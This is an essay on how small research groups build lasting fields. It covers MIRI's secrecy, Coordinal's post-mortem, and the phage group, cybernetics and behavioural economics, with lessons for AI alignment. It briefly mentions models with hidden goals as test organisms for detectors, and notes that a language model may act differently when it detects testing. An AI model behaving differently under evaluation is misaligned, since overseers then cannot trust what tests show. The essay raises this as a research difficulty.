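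Soares also wanted his colleagues to think freely, which is harder if they have to consider whether each new idea is safe to share. And writing for outsiders takes time, as Leverage also argued.

The policy didn't cover everything. Scott Garrabrant, for example, continued to publish theoretical work. By the end of 2020, MIRI had decided that its main line of undisclosed research was not making enough progress, and it began to look for other plans. It later turned to policy and public communication. The 2024 edition of the *Shallow review* classes MIRI as a governance organisation and lists its agent foundations team in the "graveyard", noting that some members continue to work on alignment elsewhere.

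MIRI has said little about what the undisclosed projects tried. Outsiders know that one of the most experienced groups in the field spent about three years on them and was disappointed, but they can't tell which ideas failed or whether a different team might do better. Withholding these details may be justified if the ideas were dangerous, but otherwise it deprives the field of useful negative results.

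#### What it cost researchers

Secrecy can also separate people inside an organisation. Jessica Taylor, who had helped Garrabrant with logical induction, later recalled that MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor left in 2017, so the practice she describes began before the public announcement. Her best-known contribution came from hearing about Garrabrant's idea the day he had it, and this rule would have made such a conversation less likely.

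The team that Soares later mentored had a similar problem. It had agreed to keep his ideas private, which was part of why it heard an outsider's objections so late.

#### When to keep a result private

The case for secrecy is strongest for a method that works and could make AI systems more capable. It is much weaker for most dead ends. But a method can fail to make a model safer and still make it more capable, and a note explaining the failure would then also explain the improvement.

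Even when the danger of publishing seems real, a group may be unable to weigh it against the benefit. Suppose its members think a result has a 50% chance of saving another safety team a month, and a 2% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a month. They would need to know how large the harm is relative to the benefit, and two careful people could give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand. It seems reasonable to ask two or three trusted outsiders in such a case, since researchers tend to think their own ideas are powerful.

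A group that decides to keep its work secret can often still publish part of the record. It could state which question it worked on, give the general reason for stopping, and name someone whom researchers can contact before starting similar work. It should also set a date to reconsider the decision. As Larissa's account of Leverage illustrates, unpublished ideas become harder to explain the longer a group builds on them, so the option to publish later is less useful than it seems.

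### Coordinal's post-mortem

Coordinal Research was a start-up that tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, such as repeating a published result with one change, and Coordinal's software would write the code, run it and return a report. Coordinal's founder began work in late 2024, raised $125,000, and parted with two co-founders, one after the other. In 2026 the founder put the company into hibernation and published an account of what had gone wrong.

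The account gives numbers for the part that went best, which was improving the system's scores on RE-Bench. This benchmark has seven AI research tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. The founder raised the system's average from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, using roughly $30,000 of computing. That average excludes outliers and comes from about 17 runs through the same seven tasks, so some of the gain may be specific to those tasks. The founder also says newer models already match or beat these scores.

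The product did much worse. When the founder finally showed it to a friend, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. The founder decided to stop unless a funder paid for the work. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, turned down a request for $1 million in April, citing a lack of research experience.

Several of the lessons would be useful to a small research group:

- Large AI companies soon offered much of what Coordinal was building. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replaced an early version of its software and later a tool for managing several agents at once.
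- The founder's standards were so high that almost nothing seemed ready to show, so the work stayed private without anyone having chosen secrecy. The founder would now publish concrete results, such as the benchmark scores, six to ten months earlier.
- A small grant can be worse than none if it keeps people trying without paying for enough work to succeed.

The last of these is the most interesting and has the least support, since it comes from one company whose founder only suggests it may be true. A small grant can also fund a cheap trial, and probably does harm only when the recipients have no stopping rule and treat the money as a reason to continue.

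The post does three of the four jobs well: it states the original bet, describes what the company built and gives candid reasons for stopping. The lessons come first and the chronology and technical details are in appendices, so another founder can read the main text in ten minutes and an engineer can read on to learn how the system ran its experiments. But the post gives so many reasons for stopping that it is hard to tell which were decisive. For example, the confusing interface might have taken a few weeks to fix, but competition from the large companies would have remained a problem even with $1 million.

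The founder keeps the code and some computing credits and says the company might return, but the post doesn't say what would justify restarting it. One condition might be that safety teams have tried the latest general-purpose agents and can name an experiment those agents still can't run for them.

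## Small groups in the early years of other sciences

It will be years before anyone knows whether today's alignment groups have produced work that others can build on, but historians can already judge this for the groups that started some older sciences. Three are useful to compare because each began with a few people from different disciplines, yet they ended very differently. The phage group helped to found molecular biology. Cybernetics produced ideas that many fields still use, but no strong discipline of its own. Behavioural economics became an established branch of economics. In each case it helps to ask who chose the problem, what the members shared, how newcomers learned the work and what lasted.

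### The phage group

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had moved to the United States, wanted to know how living things copy themselves, and phages seemed to be the simplest things that do. One phage enters a bacterium, and within about half an hour the cell bursts and releases about a hundred new phages. An experimenter can count them the next day, because each phage leaves a clear spot on a layer of bacteria.

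At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phages in New York. Luria later recalled that they were probably the only two people interested in phages for this reason, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). They arranged to do experiments together the following summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, and the American biologist Alfred Hershey soon joined them. Like the participants in Refine, they chose their own problem, but they were trained scientists and had found an experimental system that gave an answer overnight.

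Their most famous joint experiment, published in 1943, depended on this. When phages attack a bacterial culture, a few bacteria usually survive, and their descendants are resistant. Either contact with the virus makes a few bacteria resistant, or a few had already mutated before the virus arrived. Luria realised that he could separate the two explanations by counting the survivors in many small cultures:

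- If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving. The number of survivors should then differ between cultures only by luck, with a variance about equal to the average.
- If mutation comes first, a culture in which it happened early will contain a great many resistant descendants, and most other cultures will contain few or none.

In one run, 20 cultures averaged about 11 resistant colonies each. Eleven cultures had none and one had 107, so the variance was more than 60 times the average. This showed that the bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the virus. Biologists could accept this result regardless of what they thought genes were made of.

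#### The phage treaty

Until 1944, most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made it almost impossible to accumulate comparable results, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages (T1 to T7) that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

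Laboratories that study the same phage on the same strain of bacteria can check each other's results. If one finds that the phage T2 takes 20 minutes to burst a cell and another finds that it takes 35, either one has made a mistake or their conditions differ, and they can find out which by exchanging samples. If they had used different phages and bacteria, both might be right, and neither would learn anything from the other. They need no theory of heredity to compare results, only an agreed way to count phages. Anyone who later proposes a theory has to explain the same numbers as everybody else.

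The treaty also had a drawback. All seven phages kill the cells they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations, which biologists call lysogeny. Delbrück doubted for years that this happened, and he could not have seen it in the seven phages he had chosen. André Lwoff, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, demonstrated it in 1950 with a different bacterium. Lwoff had met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", but he didn't start work on lysogeny until about 1949. Many of the Americans later spent time at his institute.

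Alignment groups could make a similar agreement about model organisms. If several groups tested their detectors on the same twelve models with hidden goals, they could compare scores without first agreeing on what a goal is. But they would all miss any misbehaviour that those twelve models can't show, so the field would still need someone like Lwoff, who understood the shared work but studied something else.

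#### The summer course

In 1945 Delbrück taught his first summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor. Johnston writes in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* that Delbrück brought together a small but varied group of scientists. The phage group had no formal membership, but Caltech, where Delbrück later worked, calls the course the group's "sine qua non". During the academic year the group met at Caltech to evaluate its progress.

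Newcomers learned to do the standard experiments themselves, so they could soon check one another's results. Blue Skies Bench Space says the organisers also hoped participants would leave as "fully indoctrinated phage group members", or at least able to follow the work. It adds that virtually every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology leads back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. This lineage overstates the founders' influence, because most scientists have several teachers, and in a field that grew this fast from a small start, nearly everybody will have some link to the first members.

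Other evidence makes the phage group's influence clear. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) reports that in 1968 British experts compared the state of biology with that of physics in the first 25 years of the century. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969. Delbrück had hoped that studying life would lead to new laws of physics. It didn't, but the shared phages, the counting methods and the trained people remained useful.

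#### Did theory or X-ray data solve heredity?

Alignment researchers disagree about what to learn from this period. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa retells a story from a talk by David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could copy itself in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. He also reasoned that hereditary information must be digital so that errors can be corrected, but he got no further. Then Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson used X-ray data from crystals to find the structure of DNA.

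Kwa suggested that the study of intelligence may be similar. Von Neumann would probably have found the idea that simple principles lie behind biochemistry as compelling as alignment theorists now find the same idea about intelligence.

The commenter aysja objected that this leaves out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In *What Is Life?* (1944), Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule has to be stable, like a crystal, but can't repeat one pattern, because then it would carry almost no information. He called it an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja thought this idea guided Watson and Crick's search, and that researchers usually rely on theory to decide which facts are worth collecting. Aysja contrasted this with neuroscience, where researchers have gathered ever finer data for a century and still understand little about the brain. Kwa accepted that Schrödinger's influence seemed important and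 added a note to the dialogue. He still thought that experiment and engineering begin to matter more than theory as a field matures, but he wasn't sure which stage AI had reached.

Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016) says that Schrödinger's book and Delbrück's approach inspired Watson, Crick and their fellow prizewinner Maurice Wilkins. Schrödinger had relied heavily on an early paper by Delbrück and two colleagues.

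But biologists couldn't work out from Schrödinger's argument which molecule to study. A protein is also a long chain whose units don't simply repeat, and many biologists thought genes were made of protein. Experiments settled the question. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase grew some phages with radioactive phosphorus in their DNA and others with radioactive sulphur in their protein. Most of the phosphorus entered the bacteria, while most of the sulphur stayed outside.

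What happened next supports Kwa's original view more strongly. DNA has four "letters", so if three letters stand for one amino acid, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets, but cells make proteins from only 20 kinds of amino acid. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed a beautiful explanation. They supposed that a cell which starts reading at the wrong letter must never find a meaningful triplet. That rules out the four triplets that repeat one letter, such as AAA, because AAAAAA reads as AAA from any starting point. The other 60 fall into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. At most one triplet in each group can have a meaning, because ACGACG contains all three, so there can be at most 20 meaningful triplets, exactly the number of amino acids.

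In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei disproved a theory of the genetic code under which a triplet of identical letters coded for no amino acid. They added an RNA chain made of a single repeated letter to an extract of bacterial cells, and the extract made a chain of one kind of amino acid.

Schrödinger's idea was useful because people could learn from it roughly what to look for, and the elegant code did little lasting harm because an experiment could refute it within a few years. A group with an equally elegant theory of goals may not know of any experiment that could refute the theory. Kwa's advice to collect more data is good where such an experiment exists, but much theoretical work in alignment is meant to make it possible to design one.

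### Cybernetics

Von Neumann also belonged to a group with much wider ambitions. Its members hoped that ideas about feedback would explain machines, brains and societies. A system uses feedback when the results of its actions affect what it does next, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room or someone corrects the movement of their hand while reaching for a cup. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, an American medical charity, paid for the group's ten conferences from 1946 to 1953. In 1948 Norbert Wiener, one of the leading members, gave the subject its name in his book *Cybernetics*.

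The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the meetings. There were about 20 regular members, including the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson as well as mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and psychiatrists. They shared a theme but had no joint problem to solve. Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the conferences for the foundation, mainly wanted specialists to talk to people outside their own subjects. Between meetings, members returned to their previous work.

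They also lacked anything like the phage treaty. One of their central words was "information", for which the engineer Claude Shannon had an exact measure. A message that had probability p of being sent carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. It carries one bit whatever the toss decides, because Shannon deliberately left meaning out. That suits an engineer who has to send signals down a wire, but a psychiatrist who wants to know how a remark affects a patient cares almost entirely about meaning. Although both used the word, neither could use the other's results to check their own.

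At the last conference, McCulloch tried to summarise what the members had agreed on. He found little, except that they had come to know one another better and had learned to argue fairly.

Newcomers had no regular way to join the field. The foundation invited guests to single meetings, but there was no course, and members' students trained in their supervisors' own disciplines. Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch in 1952, and by the end neither Wiener nor von Neumann was attending. The subject thus lost the person outsiders most associated with it at about the time it most needed to recruit.

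Cybernetics acquired journals, some university departments and large institutes in the Soviet Union, but it did not become as strong a discipline as molecular biology. Engineers developed control theory, and Shannon's work grew into a separate field. John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, later said he had chosen a new term partly to avoid an association with cybernetics. Feedback may also be more useful as a tool that many sciences borrow than as a single discipline, in which case better organisation would not have changed much.

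#### The Ratio Club

In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a London dining club for younger British researchers who, as he saw it, had had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book came out. Its roughly 20 members included Alan Turing; the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who built a machine that returned itself to stability; and Grey Walter, who built small robots that moved towards light. Bates excluded professors so that everyone could speak freely. The club met often for a few years, then less and less, and held its last meeting in 1958.

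Excluding professors probably improved the conversation, but it also kept out the people who could have created jobs and degree courses. The club took on no students and had no common research programme. Bates seems to have mostly wanted good discussions rather than a new discipline, so the club probably didn't fail by his standards.

Some historians judge both groups more kindly. Philip Husbands and Owen Holland, who interviewed surviving members of the Ratio Club, describe it as a hub of British cybernetics with a lasting effect on its members' work. One member, Horace Barlow, became known for the idea that sensory nerve cells encode signals efficiently by removing the predictable part. He took this partly from information theory, which he had discussed at the club, and neuroscientists still test versions of the idea. Andrew Pickering, in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), argues that the British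 cyberneticians did science differently, by building machines that adapt and watching what happened. Jean-Pierre Dupuy traces cognitive science to the Macy meetings, though he thinks the cyberneticians fell short of their own aims.

These historians have a good case, because cybernetics shows at least two of the four signs of durable progress: other people used the results, and members took skills and ideas back to their own fields. A small alignment group that did as well could be very satisfied. The comparison with the phage group shows only that lively meetings aren't enough to produce a discipline.

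### Behavioural economics

Behavioural economists study how people's decisions differ from those of the perfectly rational people in standard economic theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published their best-known work on this by 1979, and the economist Richard Thaler had begun to collect examples of these differences. So the field had a problem to study and some important results before any foundation set up a programme.

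In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, Kahneman recalls a 1982 conversation with Eric Wanner, a psychologist at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Wanner wanted to bring psychology and economics together and asked for advice. Kahneman and Tversky told him that he couldn't honestly spend a lot of money on this, because nobody can force people to be interested in another discipline. They saw no point in encouraging psychologists to lecture economists, but thought he could usefully support the few economists who were willing to listen.

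Wanner started the programme at Sloan in 1984, and one of its first grants paid for Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Wanner became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in 1986 and continued the work there. The historian Floris Heukelom, who has written the fullest account of the programme, describes how it began as a broad attempt to connect two disciplines and moved towards supporting a core group with a sense of mission.

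#### A rival theory as a common standard

This core group had no shared organism, but its members were all challenging standard economic theory, which made exact predictions. In an experiment that Kahneman, Thaler and the economist Jack Knetsch published in 1990, half of a class of 44 students each received a coffee mug, which they could then sell to the others. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 students who valued the mugs most should have started without one. Standard theory therefore predicted that about 11 of the 22 mugs would change hands. The researchers ran the market four times, and no more than four mugs changed hands in any round. Owners typically wanted about twice as much for a mug as the other students would pay.

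The researchers had first run the same market with tokens, whose cash value they fixed for each student. The tokens traded about as often as the theory predicts, so the students understood how the market worked. Sceptical economists could dispute the explanation, but they couldn't easily dispute that the number of trades was too low, because the prediction came from their own theory.

Few alignment theories make predictions this definite. When a group finds one that does, testing it is a good project even if nobody in the group believes it, because people who disagree about other things can still agree on whether the prediction failed.

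#### The summer institutes

In 1992 the Russell Sage Foundation gave ten researchers a budget to develop behavioural economics. They included Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. In his memoir *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler says the budget began at $100,000 a year, and that the ten decided to spend it mainly on bringing in young researchers. No university then taught a graduate course in the subject, so they organised a two-week summer school for graduate students. It was first held at Berkeley in 1994, and usually ran every second year after that.

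A typical institute had about 30 participants. Sendhil Mullainathan, who attended as a graduate student, became one of the field's best-known researchers. David Laibson attended the first institute in the year he finished his doctorate, and later ran the institutes with Matthew Rabin. So the teachers were training their successors, as Delbrück had at Cold Spring Harbor.

The careers of those who attended are weak evidence of what the institutes achieved because, as with MATS, there is no comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Still, the institutes lasted only two weeks and few people in the students' own departments shared their interest, so the main benefit was probably that the students met one another.

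Behavioural economics is now an ordinary part of economics, with excellent training and secure jobs, and Kahneman and Thaler both won the Nobel Prize in the subject. But not all its results have lasted, and the field has overestimated the size of some effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published studies of "nudges", which are small changes in how people see a choice, with trials by two American organisations that run nudges for governments. On average, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by 8.7 percentage points in the published studies, but by only 1.4 points in the organisations' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to small studies being more likely to get published when they find large effects.

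### The three cases side by side

| | Phage group | Cybernetics | Behavioural economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Delbrück and Luria | The organisers chose a theme, and members kept their own problems | Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler, before the programme began |
| What the members shared | Seven phages, one bacterial strain and ways of counting | A vocabulary and an interest in feedback | A rival theory with exact predictions, and experiments to test it |
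| How newcomers trained | A summer course from 1945, then work in members' laboratories | In members' separate disciplines | A two-week summer institute from 1994 |
| What lasted | Methods, trained people and a large part of molecular biology | Ideas and tools in many fields | A branch of economics, with some effects smaller than first reported |

### How sociologists explain the growth of a specialty

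*The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes how a new field usually develops. Researchers in several places begin to explore similar problems without knowing of one another. They notice their common interest through publications and start to communicate. As they debate, they gradually agree on problems, definitions and techniques.

In 1972 Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins argued that small, emotionally intense groups drive most scientific change. They called them coherent groups. In the same year Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the phage group to show how one of them grew. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises his model in four stages:

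1. A paradigm group consists of at least two established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may not even be in contact.
2. In a network, pairs and trios talk regularly, work together and recruit others. Without a research success, the process stops here.
3. A cluster forms when people gather in one or a few institutions, usually three or more with doctorates and some students, and begin to think of themselves as a group.
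4. A specialty has regular training and recognised jobs. It also loses much of the original closeness.

Mullins thought a group's success depends above all on whether a new theoretical approach guides it or it simply moves from one research problem to the next. It also needs money, a good organiser and a place to train students. He believed most groups fail and leave no mark on their science.

The phage group fits all four stages of Mullins's model, but it can't count as a test because he built the model from it. Cybernetics is harder for the model to explain. It had a broad theoretical approach, an energetic organiser and a charity's money, yet as a discipline it never got securely past the network stage. Mullins could reply that a general idea like feedback isn't a research programme, since it didn't give students specific problems to work on. That seems right, but it makes theory less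 important to the model and shared working problems more so. The phage group also supports this change, since its members agreed on which viruses to study long before they agreed on what a gene was.

In behavioural economics, a foundation supplied much of what a group needs for Mullins's last two stages. Harvey criticises Mullins for not trying to explain how groups get such resources. A small alignment group can influence its own meetings and methods, but whether it becomes a cluster may depend more on a funder like Wanner.

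A fairer test of Griffith and Mullins's theory has to include groups that failed. Murray (1994), in *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, applied it to linguists and anthropologists. His cases range from isolated scholars to groups that dominated whole disciplines, and include theorists around whom no group formed. He ended up simplifying the theory. According to Koerner's *Linguistics and Revolution with Particular Reference to the ‘Chomskyan Revolution’*, Murray thought all coherent groups have good ideas, intellectual leadership and organisational leadership.

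Delbrück provided both kinds of leadership. In behavioural economics Wanner did much of the organising while Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler led the research. McCulloch kept the Macy meetings going but couldn't make up for the loss of Wiener. Murray's list therefore fits the three cases, but its "good ideas" item is of little help to a group trying to predict its own future, because people usually find out which ideas were good by seeing who succeeded.

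#### Intense meetings and outside criticism

John Parker and Edward Hackett studied the Resilience Alliance, a network of environmental scientists who held small, invitation-only meetings in remote places and called this "island time". According to the abstract of their article, reprinted in Ecological Sociology's *Island Time, the Resilience Alliance and Scientific Change* (2012), these short, intense meetings built trust and excitement, which helped members produce very creative work quickly. But a group then has to persuade people who weren't at the meetings, and Parker and Hackett concluded that the same closeness made scepticism from outsiders both more likely and harder to manage.

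This may partly explain how Leverage became so isolated. The phage group also spent time in isolation every summer, but its members still faced criticism. They could repeat one another's experiments, and Delbrück was famous for refusing to believe new results. Behavioural economists met for two weeks and then went back to departments full of sceptical colleagues. The Macy members also went home to critics, but each member's critics judged that member's part of the work by the standards of their own discipline, and hardly anybody could test the whole.

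The intervals between meetings may also help because people who hear less about one another's results can keep pursuing different ideas for longer, as in Zollman's model.

Parker followed the Resilience Alliance for fifteen years. In *Island Time* (Parker, 2025), he calls such groups "theory groups" and stresses faith, solidarity and fun. He argues that the usual way to study these groups, mapping who knows whom, misses how ideas arise when people are together in a room, which he considers most important. The original group tried to become a formal organisation while remaining a circle of friends, but its members split over what to do next and decided to disband (Parker, 2025, *Collapse*). Parker discloses that the leaders asked him for advice based on his research at crucial moments, and that his answers influenced what they did. This makes the last part of his study a less independent test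 of his theory.

### Winners' histories and clear experiments

Historians write mostly about groups that mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 small groups try to start a new science and 10 succeed. Nine of the 10 held intense summer meetings, so a historian who studies only those 10 will think summer meetings are very important. But if 81 of the 90 failures held them too, a group with summer meetings had a 10% chance of success, the same as a group without them. Murray's book is more useful than most because it includes some failures, but it probably still omits the groups that broke up after six months and left no papers.

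A group can also grow because the wider research community is growing. Membership of the Linguistic Society of America rose from 829 in 1950 to 4,383 in 1970, which one historian took as a sign of the appeal of Noam Chomsky's new theory of grammar. Koerner points out that the number of academics in general was also rising very fast. Koerner adds that the same historian blamed the later decline on a lack of jobs, without considering that people might have lost interest in the theory. Alignment groups that recruited well in the past few years should be equally careful about what they infer about their ideas from that growth.

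The largest difference between these fields and alignment is how quickly researchers could find out that they were wrong. Luria could count resistant colonies within days, and Kahneman and his colleagues could count traded mugs within an hour. In both cases, somebody had worked out beforehand what each explanation predicted. The early phage researchers also didn't have to worry that phages would behave differently when studied, whereas a language model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

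This makes some of their practices easier to copy than others. Four people can agree this week to use the same models, prompts and scoring rules as another group, and can teach a newcomer to reproduce a known result. But they can't decide to come up with an experiment like the fluctuation test. Luria thought of it after he and Delbrück had been working together for about two years, and they already had an organism they could use to answer their question.
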